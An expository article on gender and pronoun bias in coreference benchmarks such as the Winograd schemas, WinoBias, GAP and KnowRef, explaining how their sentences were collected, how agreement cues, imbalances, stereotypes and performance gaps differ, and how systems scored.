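# Gender and Pronoun Bias in Crowdsourced and Automatically Generated Language Benchmarks

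## Pronoun tests and the four things called bias

Coreference resolution is the task of deciding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "Maria lost her keys, so she rang a locksmith", the pronouns "her" and "she" refer to Maria, so "Maria" is their antecedent. Any name or noun that a pronoun could refer to is a candidate. Programs that translate text or extract facts from it depend on coreference resolution. Researchers also use it in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to test how well AI systems understand language.

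Many of these benchmarks test whether a system can tell which of two candidates in a short text a pronoun refers to. The texts come from researchers, paid online workers, web pages and, more recently, language models, and men and women appear in them in different numbers and roles. Such patterns can make a question too easy or make a system look fairer than it is. Researchers call most of these patterns "bias" and use the same word for several other problems.

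### Why a pronoun can be hard to resolve

A few simple cues are enough to resolve most pronouns. Grammar excludes some candidates: in "Tim blamed him", "him" cannot mean Tim. Agreement excludes others, since "she" does not normally refer to a man, nor "it" to several dogs. Readers also tend to choose the subject of the previous clause. In *Resolving Complex Cases of Definite Pronouns*, Rahman and Ng (2012) collected sentences in which none of these cues helps. One of their pairs is "Ed shouted at Tim because he crashed the car" and "Ed shouted at Tim because he was angry". Both candidates are male and singular, and the two sentences have the same structure up to "he". Readers still know at once that Tim crashed the car and that Ed was angry, because they already know that angry people shout and that people who crash cars get shouted at, which neither sentence states.

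The pronoun "it" causes the same trouble with objects. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. To tell from the adjective which object is meant, a reader has to know that an object fits in a container only if it is smaller than the space inside.

Such a pair is a Winograd schema: two nearly identical sentences, called twins, in which changing one word or phrase changes what the pronoun refers to. It is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a pair about city councillors and demonstrators. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a collection of these pairs to replace the Turing test, in which a judge chats with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine.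 They wanted a test that any adult native speaker would pass easily and that required no deception or expert judges.

Their rules require the two candidates to be of the same sort (two men, two women, two objects or two groups), so that neither gender nor number reveals which one the pronoun refers to. The rules also forbid pairs such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" and the same sentence ending in "carcinogenic", because only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic. Word association can give away the answer more subtly. Levesque and his co-authors rejected a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going fast, since "racecar" and "fast" so often occur together, and replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.

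The examiner picks one sentence of each pair at random. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that any cue that does not depend on the changed word points to the same candidate in both sentences, so it is right for one and wrong for the other. A program that always picks the most recent noun therefore has exactly a 50% chance on each question. People score around 95%.

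The design worked roughly until programs improved. In the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on a qualifying set of 60 pronoun questions. By the end of 2019 a language model had scored above 90% on the schemas themselves, partly because some could still be solved by shortcuts. Other researchers examined 273 of the sentences and found 37 that word association could solve. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs repairing, which points to the roof because roofs are repaired far more often than trees. Kocijan and his co-authors, who include Davis and Morgenstern, concluded that the test was natural and easy to mark but did not measure commonsense reasoning adequately.

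### Where the sentences come from

Winograd schemas are slow to write. Working an hour a day in the summer of 2010, Davis wrote about three an hour, and many promising first sentences could not be paired with a natural second one. Davis wrote most of the 114 schemas in an early public version, *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*. The standard set stopped growing at 285 sentences, so anyone who wanted thousands had to find another source of text.

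One alternative is to ask people who are not specialists. Rahman and Ng asked 30 undergraduates for twins. For *WINOGRANDE* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gathered tens of thousands of problems. The other alternative is to have a program find or write the sentences. For *Mind the GAP* (2018), Webster, Recasens and colleagues extracted passages from Wikipedia. For *The KNOWREF Coreference Corpus* (2018), Emami, Trichelair and colleagues searched Reddit, Wikipedia and film subtitles. Since then, researchers have also used language models to generate test sentences.

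Experts continued to write smaller sets, now to test whether a system relies on gender stereotypes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, and, independently, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, wrote sentences about people in various occupations for this purpose. The table lists the main English sets. The sizes of the older sets and WinoFlexi come from Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches*.

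| Dataset | Size | Source of the sentences | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) | 285 sentences; many studies use the first 273 | Computer scientists, by hand | Experts |
| Pronoun Disambiguation Problems (PDP) | 122 problems | Books, newspapers and magazines, with expert vetting | Experts |
| Winogender | 720 sentences from 120 templates | Researchers, by hand | Experts |
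| WinoBias | 3,160 sentences | Researchers, on two sentence patterns | Experts |
| Definite Pronoun Resolution (DPR) | 1,886 sentences | 30 undergraduates | Non-specialists |
| WinoFlexi | 270 sentences | Crowd workers | Crowd workers |
| WinoGrande | 43,972 problems; 12,282 after filtering | Crowd workers | Crowd workers |
| GAP | 8,908 pronoun–name pairs in 4,454 passages | Wikipedia | Automatic extraction, human labels |
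| KnowRef | 8,724 sentences | Reddit, Wikipedia, OpenSubtitles | Automatic extraction; human labels for the test part only |

GAP's size is the number of pronoun-name pairs, with each pronoun counted twice, once with each of the two names, while the sizes of the other sets are numbers of sentences or problems.

### Four meanings of one word

*Bias* has no settled meaning in this literature. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a critical survey, found that even papers on the same language task define it differently and sometimes inconsistently. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) finds similar confusion across machine learning, where some authors mean uneven performance across groups and others mean predictions that depend on a group attribute. For pronoun tests, it helps to distinguish four things called bias.

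An agreement cue is a match in gender or number between the pronoun and only one candidate. In "James thanked Jessica because she had fixed the bike", a program can choose Jessica from the names and the gender of "she" alone. Agreement cues are one kind of annotation artifact, an unintended pattern that lets a model guess the label without doing the task. Sakaguchi and colleagues use "bias" to mean annotation artifacts in general, and one of their examples is a sentence in which lions eat zebras because "they" are predators. Calling WinoGrande "debiased" therefore does not imply that it is free of gender bias.

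An imbalance is a difference in how often men and women appear. "Paul rang George, but he was out" is blameless as a single sentence. The imbalance exists only in the count, for instance when a set has three sentences about Paul and George for every one about Joan and Susan. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the shares in the dataset with the shares in a reference population:

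B = Σ P(dataset share) × log (dataset share / reference share), summed over the groups,

where P(dataset share) is simply the group's share of the dataset. If the set is 75% masculine and the reference is half and half, B = 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, or about 0.13. Equal shares give 0. The result depends on the reference. WinoBias has equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, but it also gives each of its 40 occupations the same 2.5% share, and against the real US workforce, in which teachers alone make up 6.9% of these jobs, Zhang and colleagues calculate a divergence of 0.16.

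A stereotype links a role to a gender. WinoBias contains the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", where "she" is the physician. The sentence is anti-stereotypical, because its correct answer goes against the common association. With "he" it would be pro-stereotypical. One measure of the association in a dataset is pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

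PMI(she, secretary) = log [ P(she, secretary) / (P(she) × P(secretary)) ].

Suppose half the sentences in a set pair "she" with a secretary and the other half pair "he" with a physician. "She" and "secretary" occur together with probability 0.5, compared with 0.25 if pronoun and occupation were independent, so their PMI is log 2. If each occupation occurs equally often with each pronoun, the PMI is zero.

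A performance gap is a difference between a model's scores on two groups of examples. Suppose a system correctly resolves "Alan paid Rob because he had mended the roof" but fails when the names are Anna and Ruth and the pronoun is "she". If this happens across many such sentences, the system has a performance gap. Unlike an agreement cue, an imbalance or a stereotype in the text, a gap depends on the model as well as the dataset. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (2019) similarly distinguishes the origins of bias, such as unrepresentative samples or skewed labels, from the disparities in outcomes and errors that may follow.

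Researchers also measure gaps in ways that can't be converted into one another. Webster and colleagues divide the feminine F1 score by the masculine one, so 1 means equality. F1 combines precision, the share of a system's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it finds. Zhao and colleagues subtract the F1 score on anti-stereotypical sentences from the score on pro-stereotypical ones, so 0 means equality. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measures calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On Winogender, GPT-J-6B had the lowest calibration error overall but still did markedly worse on female pronouns.

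### Each one can occur without the others

A test set can easily have agreement cues and no other flaw. For example, half the sentences could say that James thanked Jessica because "she" fixed the bike, and the other half that Jessica thanked James because "he" did. Men and women would appear equally often and no job titles would occur, but a program could answer every question by matching the pronoun's gender to the names.

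The Winograd sets have the opposite fault. Their rules exclude agreement cues, so gender doesn't help answer any single question, but the rules don't specify how many of the sentences should be about women. Webster and colleagues found that 28% and 33% of the gendered pronouns were feminine in two Winograd Schema Challenge sets, and 27% in the training part of DPR.

Stereotypes also survive equal pronoun counts. In the imaginary set of secretaries and physicians, "she" and "he" occur equally often and the job titles have no grammatical gender, yet each title always appears with the same pronoun. WinoBias pairs every occupation equally often with each pronoun, so the PMI between occupation and pronoun is zero, but Zhang and colleagues point out that half its sentences follow the stereotype by construction and the other half go against it. Three coreference systems scored on average 21.1 F1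 points higher on the pro-stereotypical sentences than on the anti-stereotypical ones, even though the set has equal counts and no agreement cue.

An imbalance in the test data does not determine the size or even the direction of a performance gap. The test part of OntoNotes, a large general corpus that researchers use for coreference, has 2,091 masculine pronoun–name pairs and 1,095 feminine ones. Webster and colleagues ran four systems on it. The ratio of feminine to masculine scores was 0.75 for one neural system, 0.99 for another, and 1.12 for an older system based on hand-written rules, which did better on the feminine pairs. However, imbalance in training data may well contribute to a gap in systems that learn from it.

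The link between stereotypes and performance is also weaker than it appears, at least when "groups" means the people who use a system. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, illustrate this with an imaginary population of northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners. Each group uses the name of one other group as a negative word, and southerners use "northern". A sentiment classifier trained on their texts learns that all four names are negative. If an engineer removes the negative association from "northern" to be fair to northerners, they gain nothing, because they never use the word that way, and southerners are worse off because the program no longer recognizes their complaints.

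Cabello and colleagues then measured how strongly each of 13 language models associated occupations with "he" or "she", and how much better its guesses at a missing word matched one gender's choices than the other's. They found no consistent relation between the two. RoBERTa-base, for example, was among the most skewed by one measure of association but had the smallest gap between men and women by one measure of performance. The evidence is modest, since the models all predate chatbots, the three association measures often disagreed, and the paper reports only the direction of each correlation. Still, it casts doubt on the assumption that removing a stereotype makes a system work equally well for everyone.

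Filtering, the removal of examples by a rule or an algorithm, can therefore fix one of these problems and leave the others unchanged. The GAP extraction program accepted only passages in which both names matched the pronoun's gender, which removed the agreement cue. The resulting passages had nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one, and the researchers had to correct that separately by sampling more of the feminine passages. AFLite, the algorithm used to produce the smaller WinoGrande, removes the problems whose answers simple classifiers predict most easily. It might catch a stereotype, if the stereotype helps to predict the answer. It does not detect a surplus of male pairs over female pairs, because knowing that both candidates are men does not help a classifier choose between them.

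## Gender and number agreement as a giveaway

The agreement cue is the easiest of these flaws to define exactly. Take a pronoun p and a candidate c, and let agree(c, p) be 1 if c can have the gender and number that p expresses, and 0 if it can't. A text with candidates A and B contains an agreement cue when

agree(A, p) + agree(B, p) = 1.

If only one of the two candidates agrees with the pronoun in gender and number, a program can resolve the pronoun from agreement alone. If both agree, it needs other information. If neither does, the pronoun refers to something else.

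In "Anna met Peter on the day she moved to Leeds", gender alone shows that "she" is Anna. In "The boys met the priest on the day he moved to Leeds", everyone is male, but number shows that "he" is the priest, the only single person mentioned. Neither gender nor number identifies "she" in a sentence from KnowRef, "Wanda tries to apologize to Rose, but she refuses to accept." Both women fit the pronoun, so the reader has to know that the person who receives an apology is the one who accepts or refuses it.

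The value of agree(c, p) depends on what people know about the words. "Alex" can be a man or a woman, so the name fits both "he" and "she". "They" can refer to one person or several, which weakens the number cue in English. Other languages have more cues. In French, a trophy (*le trophée*) is masculine and a suitcase (*la valise*) is feminine, so the pronoun in a literal translation of the trophy sentence would reveal the answer. The French and Portuguese translators of the Winograd schemas had to change some of the content to avoid such cues, as Kocijan and colleagues note in their 2020 review.

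### The gender and number dictionary

Coreference systems have long used agreement to narrow down what a pronoun could refer to. In "Tom bought a puppy. It is adorable", an example from the survey *Anaphora and Coreference Resolution* (2018), the program rules out Tom, leaving the puppy. To do this for any text, the program needs the gender and number of every noun that may appear, but most English nouns don't show gender in their form.

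Bergsma and Lin (2006), in *Bootstrapping Path-Based Pronoun Resolution*, got this information by counting pronouns in 85 gigabytes of news articles. They first had to find out which nouns the pronouns referred to, which is the problem that the counts were meant to help solve. Their way round it was to look at sentence patterns. In "John needs his friend", "his" usually means John. In "John needs his support", it means someone else. For each pattern they counted how often its two ends held pronouns of the same kind, such as "he" and "his", and how often they held different ones, such as "he" and "her". They then calculated

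C = same / (same + different).

A pattern that occurs 90 times with matching pronouns and 10 times with different ones has C = 0.9. If C was high enough, they assumed that the two ends of the pattern always referred to the same person or thing. "X lost Y's job" is one such pattern, so "the president lost his job" adds one to the masculine count for "president". The resulting dictionary covers over three million nouns and gives the percentage of each noun's uses that fell into each of four classes.

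| Word | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral | Plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| president | 94.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| company | 0.6 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 1.2 |
| wife | 9.9 | 83.3 | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| Pat | 58.3 | 30.6 | 6.2 | 4.9 |

Bergsma and Lin's system resolved 73.9% of the pronouns in their main test set correctly with the gender scores and 65.8% when trained without them. Removing either of the other two kinds of statistics lowered accuracy by less than three points. The dictionary soon became a shared resource. When Pradhan (2011) and others organized a coreference competition for 23 teams, they allowed a ready-made table of gender and number even in the track that barred most outside data.

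Stanford's rule-based system also used the dictionary. Lee and colleagues, in *Deterministic Coreference Resolution Based on Entity-Centric, Precision-Ranked Rules* (2013), describe ten passes through a text, the last of which handles most pronouns. The program checks earlier nouns in a fixed order that favours subjects and picks the first one that agrees with the pronoun in number, gender and a few other properties. If it has no information about a property, it treats that property as matching. Given "James thanked Jessica because she had fixed the bike", it would reject James on gender and accept Jessica. Given "James thanked John because he had fixed the bike", it would pick James, although John fixed the bike.

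The table also shows a weakness, because "president" scores as more firmly masculine than "wife" does as feminine. The entry for "wife" reflects what the word means, with some counting errors, while the entry for "president" reflects who held such posts in one year of news. A program that uses the dictionary cannot tell the difference, so for occupations its agreement rule applies a stereotype. Rudinger and colleagues found that the dictionary lists "doctor" as 9.2% female and "manager" as 5.18% female, although 38.5% of American managers were women. They also measured how strongly the Stanford system preferred "she" to "he" for each of 60 occupations. The preference correlated at 0.87 with the dictionary and at 0.55 with employment statistics, where 1 would be a perfect match. In 68% of sentence pairs that differed only in "he" and "she", the system gave two different answers.

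### How KnowRef removed the cue

Emami and colleagues, who published the final version of KnowRef in 2019, wanted natural sentences in which agreement does not help. Their trick was to collect sentences that did contain the cue, use it to find the answer, and then delete it. The pipeline had these steps:

1. They split English Wikipedia, film subtitles and Reddit comments into sentences and kept those of 9 to 33 words that began with a capital letter and contained no mathematics.
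2. They kept sentences with a single connective, such as "but", "because" or a semicolon, that had a pronoun after it and none before it.
3. With an automatic grammar tagger, they kept sentences that had exactly two noun phrases before the connective and repeated neither of them after it. A repeated name would suggest that the pronoun meant the other person. About 100,000 sentences passed.
4. They kept only the sentences in which both noun phrases referred to people.
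5. For the training set, they kept Reddit sentences with one man's name and one woman's name, according to a list of 40,000 names. That reduced 70,000 sentences to about 7,500.

They illustrate the next step with the names James, Jessica and Jane. Suppose a sentence reads "James phoned Jessica, but she was asleep." The program looks up both names, finds that only Jessica can be "she", and records Jessica as the answer. It then replaces James with Jane, which gives "Jane phoned Jessica, but she was asleep." Both names now fit the pronoun, and no person had to label the sentence. Sometimes the pronoun changed too, as when a sentence about Tom and Vanessa with "she" became one about Tom and Alex with "he".

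The researchers had one annotator check the labels of 100 random training sentences. The annotator judged 86 labels right and 11 wrong, and found 3 sentences unresolvable. With a sample of that size, the true share of right labels could easily be anywhere between 78% and 91%. If the sample is typical, about 800 of the 7,455 training sentences are mislabeled.

Some of these errors probably come from the method itself. Someone who writes "Anna met Peter on the day she moved to Leeds" can rely on gender to make "she" clear. If Ruth replaces Peter, the sentence has no clear answer, yet the program still records Anna. Judging by the test set, this happens fairly often. Emami and colleagues built it from Wikipedia and film subtitles, so that habits of style on Reddit could not help a model, and again replaced names so that both matched. Six people then labeled each of 2,000 sentences with one of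 the names, "neither" or "unclear". At least five of the six agreed on one name in 1,269 sentences, which became the test set. More than a third of the sentences failed, though some may have been unintelligible before the names were replaced.

In the finished KnowRef corpus, 52.7% of the pronouns are masculine and 47.3% feminine, and the first name is the right answer 50.7% of the time. GAP needed resampling to reach a similar balance, but KnowRef did not, probably in large part because each of its training sentences had to mention a man and a woman.

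### Scores and name switching

Six native English speakers scored 92% on a random sample of 100 problems. The table gives the automatic systems' results on the test set. CoNLL is the general coreference data from the 2011 and 2012 competitions. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and Emami and colleagues trained it further on KnowRef. The last two columns give the results after they added a copy of every KnowRef training sentence with the two names swapped.

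| System | Training data | Accuracy | Consistency | Accuracy, switched copies added | Consistency, switched copies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford rule-based | hand-written rules | 52% | 0% | – | – |
| Stanford statistical | CoNLL | 50% | 76% | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning | CoNLL | 49% | 66% | – | – |
| Latent tree | CoNLL | 54% | 78% | – | – |
| End-to-end neural | CoNLL | 60% | 62% | – | – |
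| End-to-end neural | KnowRef | 58% | 66% | 61% | 71% |
| End-to-end neural | KnowRef and CoNLL | 65% | 67% | 66% | 75% |
| BERT | KnowRef | 61% | 69% | 71% | 89% |

Accuracy here counts only the sentences for which a system chose exactly one of the two names. This overstates the performance of the end-to-end system trained on CoNLL, which made no choice in 42% of cases and was right on only 35% of all sentences. After training on both datasets, it was right on 52% of all sentences, a much larger gain than the one in the table.

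Systems that did well on older, general coreference data scored close to chance when gender and number agreement did not help identify the answer. Emami and colleagues conclude that the older data contains few sentences that require knowledge of the situation.

Consistency is the share of sentences for which a model changes its answer when the two candidates swap places. The idea came from earlier work on the Winograd schemas, where 131 of 273 sentences still make sense after the swap, according to Kocijan and colleagues. In KnowRef both candidates are names of the same gender, so the swap nearly always works. For example, "Alex tells Paulo, but he does not believe him" becomes "Paulo tells Alex, but he does not believe him." The right answer changes from Paulo to Alex, so the model's answer should change too.

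The rule-based system never changed its answer when the names were swapped. Emami and colleagues attribute this to its gender dictionary, which scores each name separately, so one of two men's names may count as more masculine than the other. The system can therefore still use gender scores to choose between names when the agreement cue is gone. BERT sometimes did something similar without a dictionary. Given a sentence in which the cyclist Poulidor was no match for Merckx although "he" offered much resistance, it correctly chose Poulidor, but it chose Poulidor again after the names were swapped.

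A high consistency score does not by itself show that a system uses context. A program that always picks the first name would change its answer every time the names are swapped, so it would reach 100% consistency with an accuracy of about 51%. Emami and colleagues take the scores between 62% and 78% as a sign that the systems partly use context, but the statistical system had a consistency of 76% while its accuracy was exactly at chance. A preference for one position in the sentence could explain that result just as well. The measure does detect a model that keeps choosing the same name after the swap.

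Adding the switched sentences to the training data, which the researchers call antecedent switching, teaches a model that the names themselves don't indicate the answer. Each pair of names now occurs twice in the same situation with opposite answers. BERT gained 10 points of accuracy and 20 points of consistency. Since both rose, a preference for position alone can't explain the gains. The end-to-end system became more consistent but gained only one to three points of accuracy, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

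Emami and colleagues also tried the method on GAP to see whether it reduced gender bias. They trained BERT on GAP's own training passages, with and without switched copies. With the copies, the F1 score rose from 69.2 to 71.1, and the ratio of feminine to masculine scores went from 1.02 to 1.00. The change in the ratio is too small to support much of a conclusion, because BERT was already within 0.02 of equality and they do not report how much the ratio varies between training runs. Two simple rules based on sentence structure, which learn nothing from data, had ratios of 0.93 and 0.95 on the same test. It is also not obvious why switching should affect the ratio, because exchanging two women's names does not change the gender of anyone in the passage.

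### What the rest of the sentence still reveals

Replacing James with Jane removes the agreement cue but leaves the other words as someone wrote them about a man and a woman. In "James proposed to Jessica, and she said yes," the pronoun still refers to Jessica after the replacement. If people on Reddit mostly write about men proposing to women, then in training sentences about proposals "she" will usually refer to the person who received the proposal and "he" to the person who made it. A model could learn this stereotype and answer from the pronoun and the verb alone.

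This is an inference from the way the pipeline works. Emami and colleagues did not test it, and their consistency score could not have detected it, because exchanging Jane and Jessica leaves "she" and the proposal in place. Antecedent switching doesn't help either, because the switched copy contains the same link between "she" and the person who received the proposal. Changing the pronoun as well, as in the sentence about Tom and Vanessa, would break the link, but they do not report how often that happened. A simple, direct test would be to copy every test sentence with the other gender throughout ("John proposed to Jack, and he said yes") and compare the scores. The effect may well be small, since many sentences describe things like phone calls, in which neither role is typical of men or women.

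The closest evidence comes from the Winograd schemas. In *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) replaced the names in 155 sentences with names of the other gender, without moving the right answer. For example, a sentence in which Sid explained his theory to Mark became one about Lucy and Emma. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 69.8% on the full set of 285 original sentences and 53.6% on the 155 altered ones, little better than chance. It kept its original choice after the names changed in only 61% of cases. People scored 97.9% on the originals and 92.3% on the altered sentences.

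A good part of this drop came from unfamiliar names, whatever their gender, so it is weaker evidence than it first seems that gender and situation interact in the model. Abdou and colleagues also tested a version in which they replaced names with others of the same gender, and other nouns with synonyms. RoBERTa's score fell to 57.5% there too, and BERT kept its answer in only 68% of cases, compared with 88% when the gender changed. After training on WinoGrande, RoBERTa scored 86.5% on the gender-switched sentences and 88.4% on the originals, so training on many similar problems removed most of the weakness. The study is also only indirect evidence about KnowRef, because Winograd schemas did not start out as sentences about one man and one woman.

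Another difficulty is that many of KnowRef's test sentences came from Wikipedia, which also supplied most of BERT's training text. Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, searched the training text of BERT and RoBERTa for sentences similar to the test questions and found that almost every KnowRef question closely matched a sentence in English Wikipedia. The source sentences still have their agreement cues. The sentence about Wanda and Rose, for example, was originally about Warren and Rose, so a model trained on the original has in effect been given the answer.

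The researchers explain the mechanism with the sentence "George comforted Melissa because she was very upset." The pronoun "she" shows that the person being comforted is the upset one, which is what a model needs to know to resolve "he" in "Jim comforted Kevin because he was so upset." An exact copy of the second sentence would not help, because it is just as ambiguous. Their results fit this account. On the Winograd schemas, BERT scored 79.2% on the 53 questions for which they found a similar sentence and 69.5% on the other 220. For RoBERTa, the advantage disappeared when they counted only the closest matches, most of which were exact copies. They caution that the questions with matches may be easier for some other reason, and they did not report the same comparison for the original KnowRef.

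To fix this, they built KnowRef-60K, a set of 64,301 problems from Reddit comments that neither model had been trained on. This time, people supplied the answers. BERT scored 67.9% and RoBERTa 76.6%. Having a similar sentence in the training text raised BERT's score by about two points but did not help RoBERTa. Both models had been trained on other Winograd-style sets but not on KnowRef itself, so BERT's 67.9% is not directly comparable with its earlier 71%.

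### Agreement in newer language models

Current language models have no separate dictionary or agreement rule, but they follow agreement closely when nothing interferes. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025) tested three models on 74 pairs of unfinished sentences that differed only in whether the object was singular or plural. Llama gave a singular pronoun an average probability of 0.352 after a singular object and 0.012 after a plural one. For plural pronouns, the figures were 0.009 and 0.467. Aya and Qwen showed the same pattern.

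The evidence for gender is similar. In *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025), a model continued short texts, and when it mentioned a person again, the gender overwhelmingly matched the first mention. German is a harder case because every noun has a grammatical gender, which the pronoun usually follows. *GRUFF* (2026) reports near-perfect agreement for the traditional masculine and feminine pronouns, even when no earlier sentence had shown which pronoun to use.

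*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) reverses the usual task of choosing a name for a given pronoun. The model must choose a pronoun for a person whose pronoun the text has already established. For example, a text might introduce a plumber with "her" and later need another pronoun for the plumber. Models mostly chose correctly when the text had mentioned only the plumber. When one sentence about someone else came in between, such as a tenant waiting for "his" lunch, accuracy fell by 34 percentage points on average across 37 model versions. People scored nearly 100% on the same task.

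The size of the fall varies widely between models. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) gives these accuracies for models of 2024, which are well behind the best ones of late 2026:

| Model | No distractor | One distractor | "He", one distractor | "She", one distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.4% | 48.8% | 51.2% | 33.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.6% | 80.4% | 88.7% | 71.4% |
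| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.2% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 84.5% |

Without a distractor, Llama was almost equally accurate on "he" (91.0%) and "she" (90.4%). Adding a distractor widened the gap to 18 points in favor of "he". A test with only one person in each text would therefore have shown almost no gap for Llama. Qwen was more accurate on "she".

A pronoun that refers to someone else seems to influence a model's choice of pronoun more than other features of the text do. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) measured how well different features of a prompt predicted the pronoun a model produced, including the stereotype attached to the person's role, the grammatical case and the order of the options. Once the prompt contained an earlier pronoun for a different person, the gender of that pronoun became the best predictor. KnowRef could not have revealed this weakness, because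 it asks a model to choose between two names of the same gender, never between "he" and "she".

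## Balancing masculine and feminine pronouns in text taken from the web

KnowRef's nearly even split between masculine and feminine pronouns is unusual, as many other collections have a far higher share of masculine pronouns. In 2018 Webster and colleagues compared the feminine share of gendered pronouns in several corpora with the share in passages their own program had extracted from Wikipedia. One of these corpora, WikiCoref, consists of 30 Wikipedia articles in which annotators marked all the coreference.

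| Source | Feminine share of gendered pronouns |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages, as first extracted for GAP | about 10% (nine masculine to one feminine) |
| WikiCoref | 12% |
| OntoNotes, training and development parts | under 20% |
| OntoNotes, test part | under 25% |
| DPR, training part | 27% |
| Two Winograd Schema Challenge sets | 28% and 33% |

Men and women also appear in different roles. Zhao and colleagues found that phrases referring to men in OntoNotes were more than twice as likely to contain a job title as phrases referring to women, and that this held across genres. A system trained on OntoNotes therefore has few examples of women to learn from, and few of those mention a woman's job.

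### Why Wikipedia yields so few feminine passages

The GAP program found nine masculine passages in Wikipedia for every feminine one. This is partly because fewer than 15% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, and the pronouns in an article often refer to its subject. That alone would produce a ratio of about six to one.

Part of the rest may come from the rule that both names must match the pronoun's gender. If three quarters of the names in a corpus are men's and names occur together at random, the probability that two neighboring names are both men's is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, and the probability that both are women's is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. A ratio of three to one among single names becomes nine to one among pairs. Real names do not mix at random, since an article about a women's football team mentions many women together, and Webster and colleagues did not measure this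 effect. Still, any method that looks for two candidates of the same gender will probably magnify an existing imbalance.

The feminine passages also tend to cover different topics from the masculine ones. Webster and colleagues noticed that many feminine pronouns in Wikipedia refer to characters in films and television series. They also cite earlier research showing that women's biographies are more likely than men's to mention marriage or divorce. Both patterns caused problems when the researchers later tried to balance the number of masculine and feminine pronouns.

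### How GAP evens out the counts

The extraction program looked for three arrangements of two names and a pronoun:

- The pronoun comes last, as in "Helen visited Ruth before she left for Cairo." Both names are in one sentence, and the pronoun is in the same sentence or the next.
- The pronoun comes between the names, as in "Helen ran the shop. After she retired, Ruth bought it."
- The pronoun comes first, as in "When she reached the station, Helen phoned Ruth."

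The program rejected a passage if it mentioned anyone else the pronoun could refer to between the pronoun and the two names. For the second and third arrangements, the program also required the pronoun to be in an opening clause or phrase such as "After she retired". Without this condition, a pronoun in the second arrangement would refer to the first name too often.

Webster and colleagues then chose which passages to send to human raters, following five balancing rules:

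1. They took at most three passages per article for each gender, to cover many subjects.
2. They sampled feminine passages at a higher rate, so that the genders were equal in number.
3. Passages with the pronoun last were seven times as common as the other two kinds together. They sampled more of the other two until the ratio was six to one to one.
4. They took equal numbers of passages that mention the subject of the article and passages that do not, because a program could otherwise do well by always choosing the subject.
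5. They balanced how often the first and the second name were right, so that order would not give away the answer.

This left 8,604 passages. Three raters read each one and decided whether the pronoun referred to the first name, the second, both or neither. All three agreed in 73% of cases, and the researchers dropped the 194 passages on which no two raters agreed.

Removing the passages that raters had labeled "both" upset the balance between the genders. Raters chose this label when the two names belonged to one person, or to an actor and the character she plays. For example, one passage introduces Ruby Buckton, a character in an Australian soap opera, names the actress Rebecca Breeds, and continues with "She debuted". Raters labeled 1,016 passages "both", and many of these were feminine because Wikipedia often gives a woman's stage name or married name beside another name. After removing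 them, the researchers discarded masculine passages until the numbers were equal again. They also kept only one passage per article for each form of the pronoun, such as "his" or "him". The final set has 4,454 passages, about half of those the raters had read.

A test with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns gives both equal weight in the overall score. Suppose a system is right on 70% of masculine questions and 60% of feminine ones. On a test with nine masculine questions for every feminine one, it scores 69%, so its weakness on feminine pronouns lowers its score by only one point. On a balanced test it scores 65%. A developer who wants a high score on GAP therefore has a reason to improve the system's handling of feminine pronouns. But the GAP score does not estimate how well the system would do on an ordinary sample of Wikipedia.

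### Scores by gender

Webster and colleagues tested four existing systems: Stanford's rule-based system, two later ones by Clark and Manning and by Wiseman and colleagues, and the end-to-end neural system also used in the KnowRef experiments. The table gives F1 scores on GAP's development set and the ratio of feminine to masculine scores. The last column gives the same ratio for pronouns and names in OntoNotes.

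| System | Masculine F1, GAP | Feminine F1, GAP | Ratio, GAP | Ratio, OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford rule-based | 55.4 | 45.5 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Clark and Manning | 58.5 | 51.3 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Wiseman and colleagues | 68.4 | 59.9 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| End-to-end neural | 67.2 | 62.2 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

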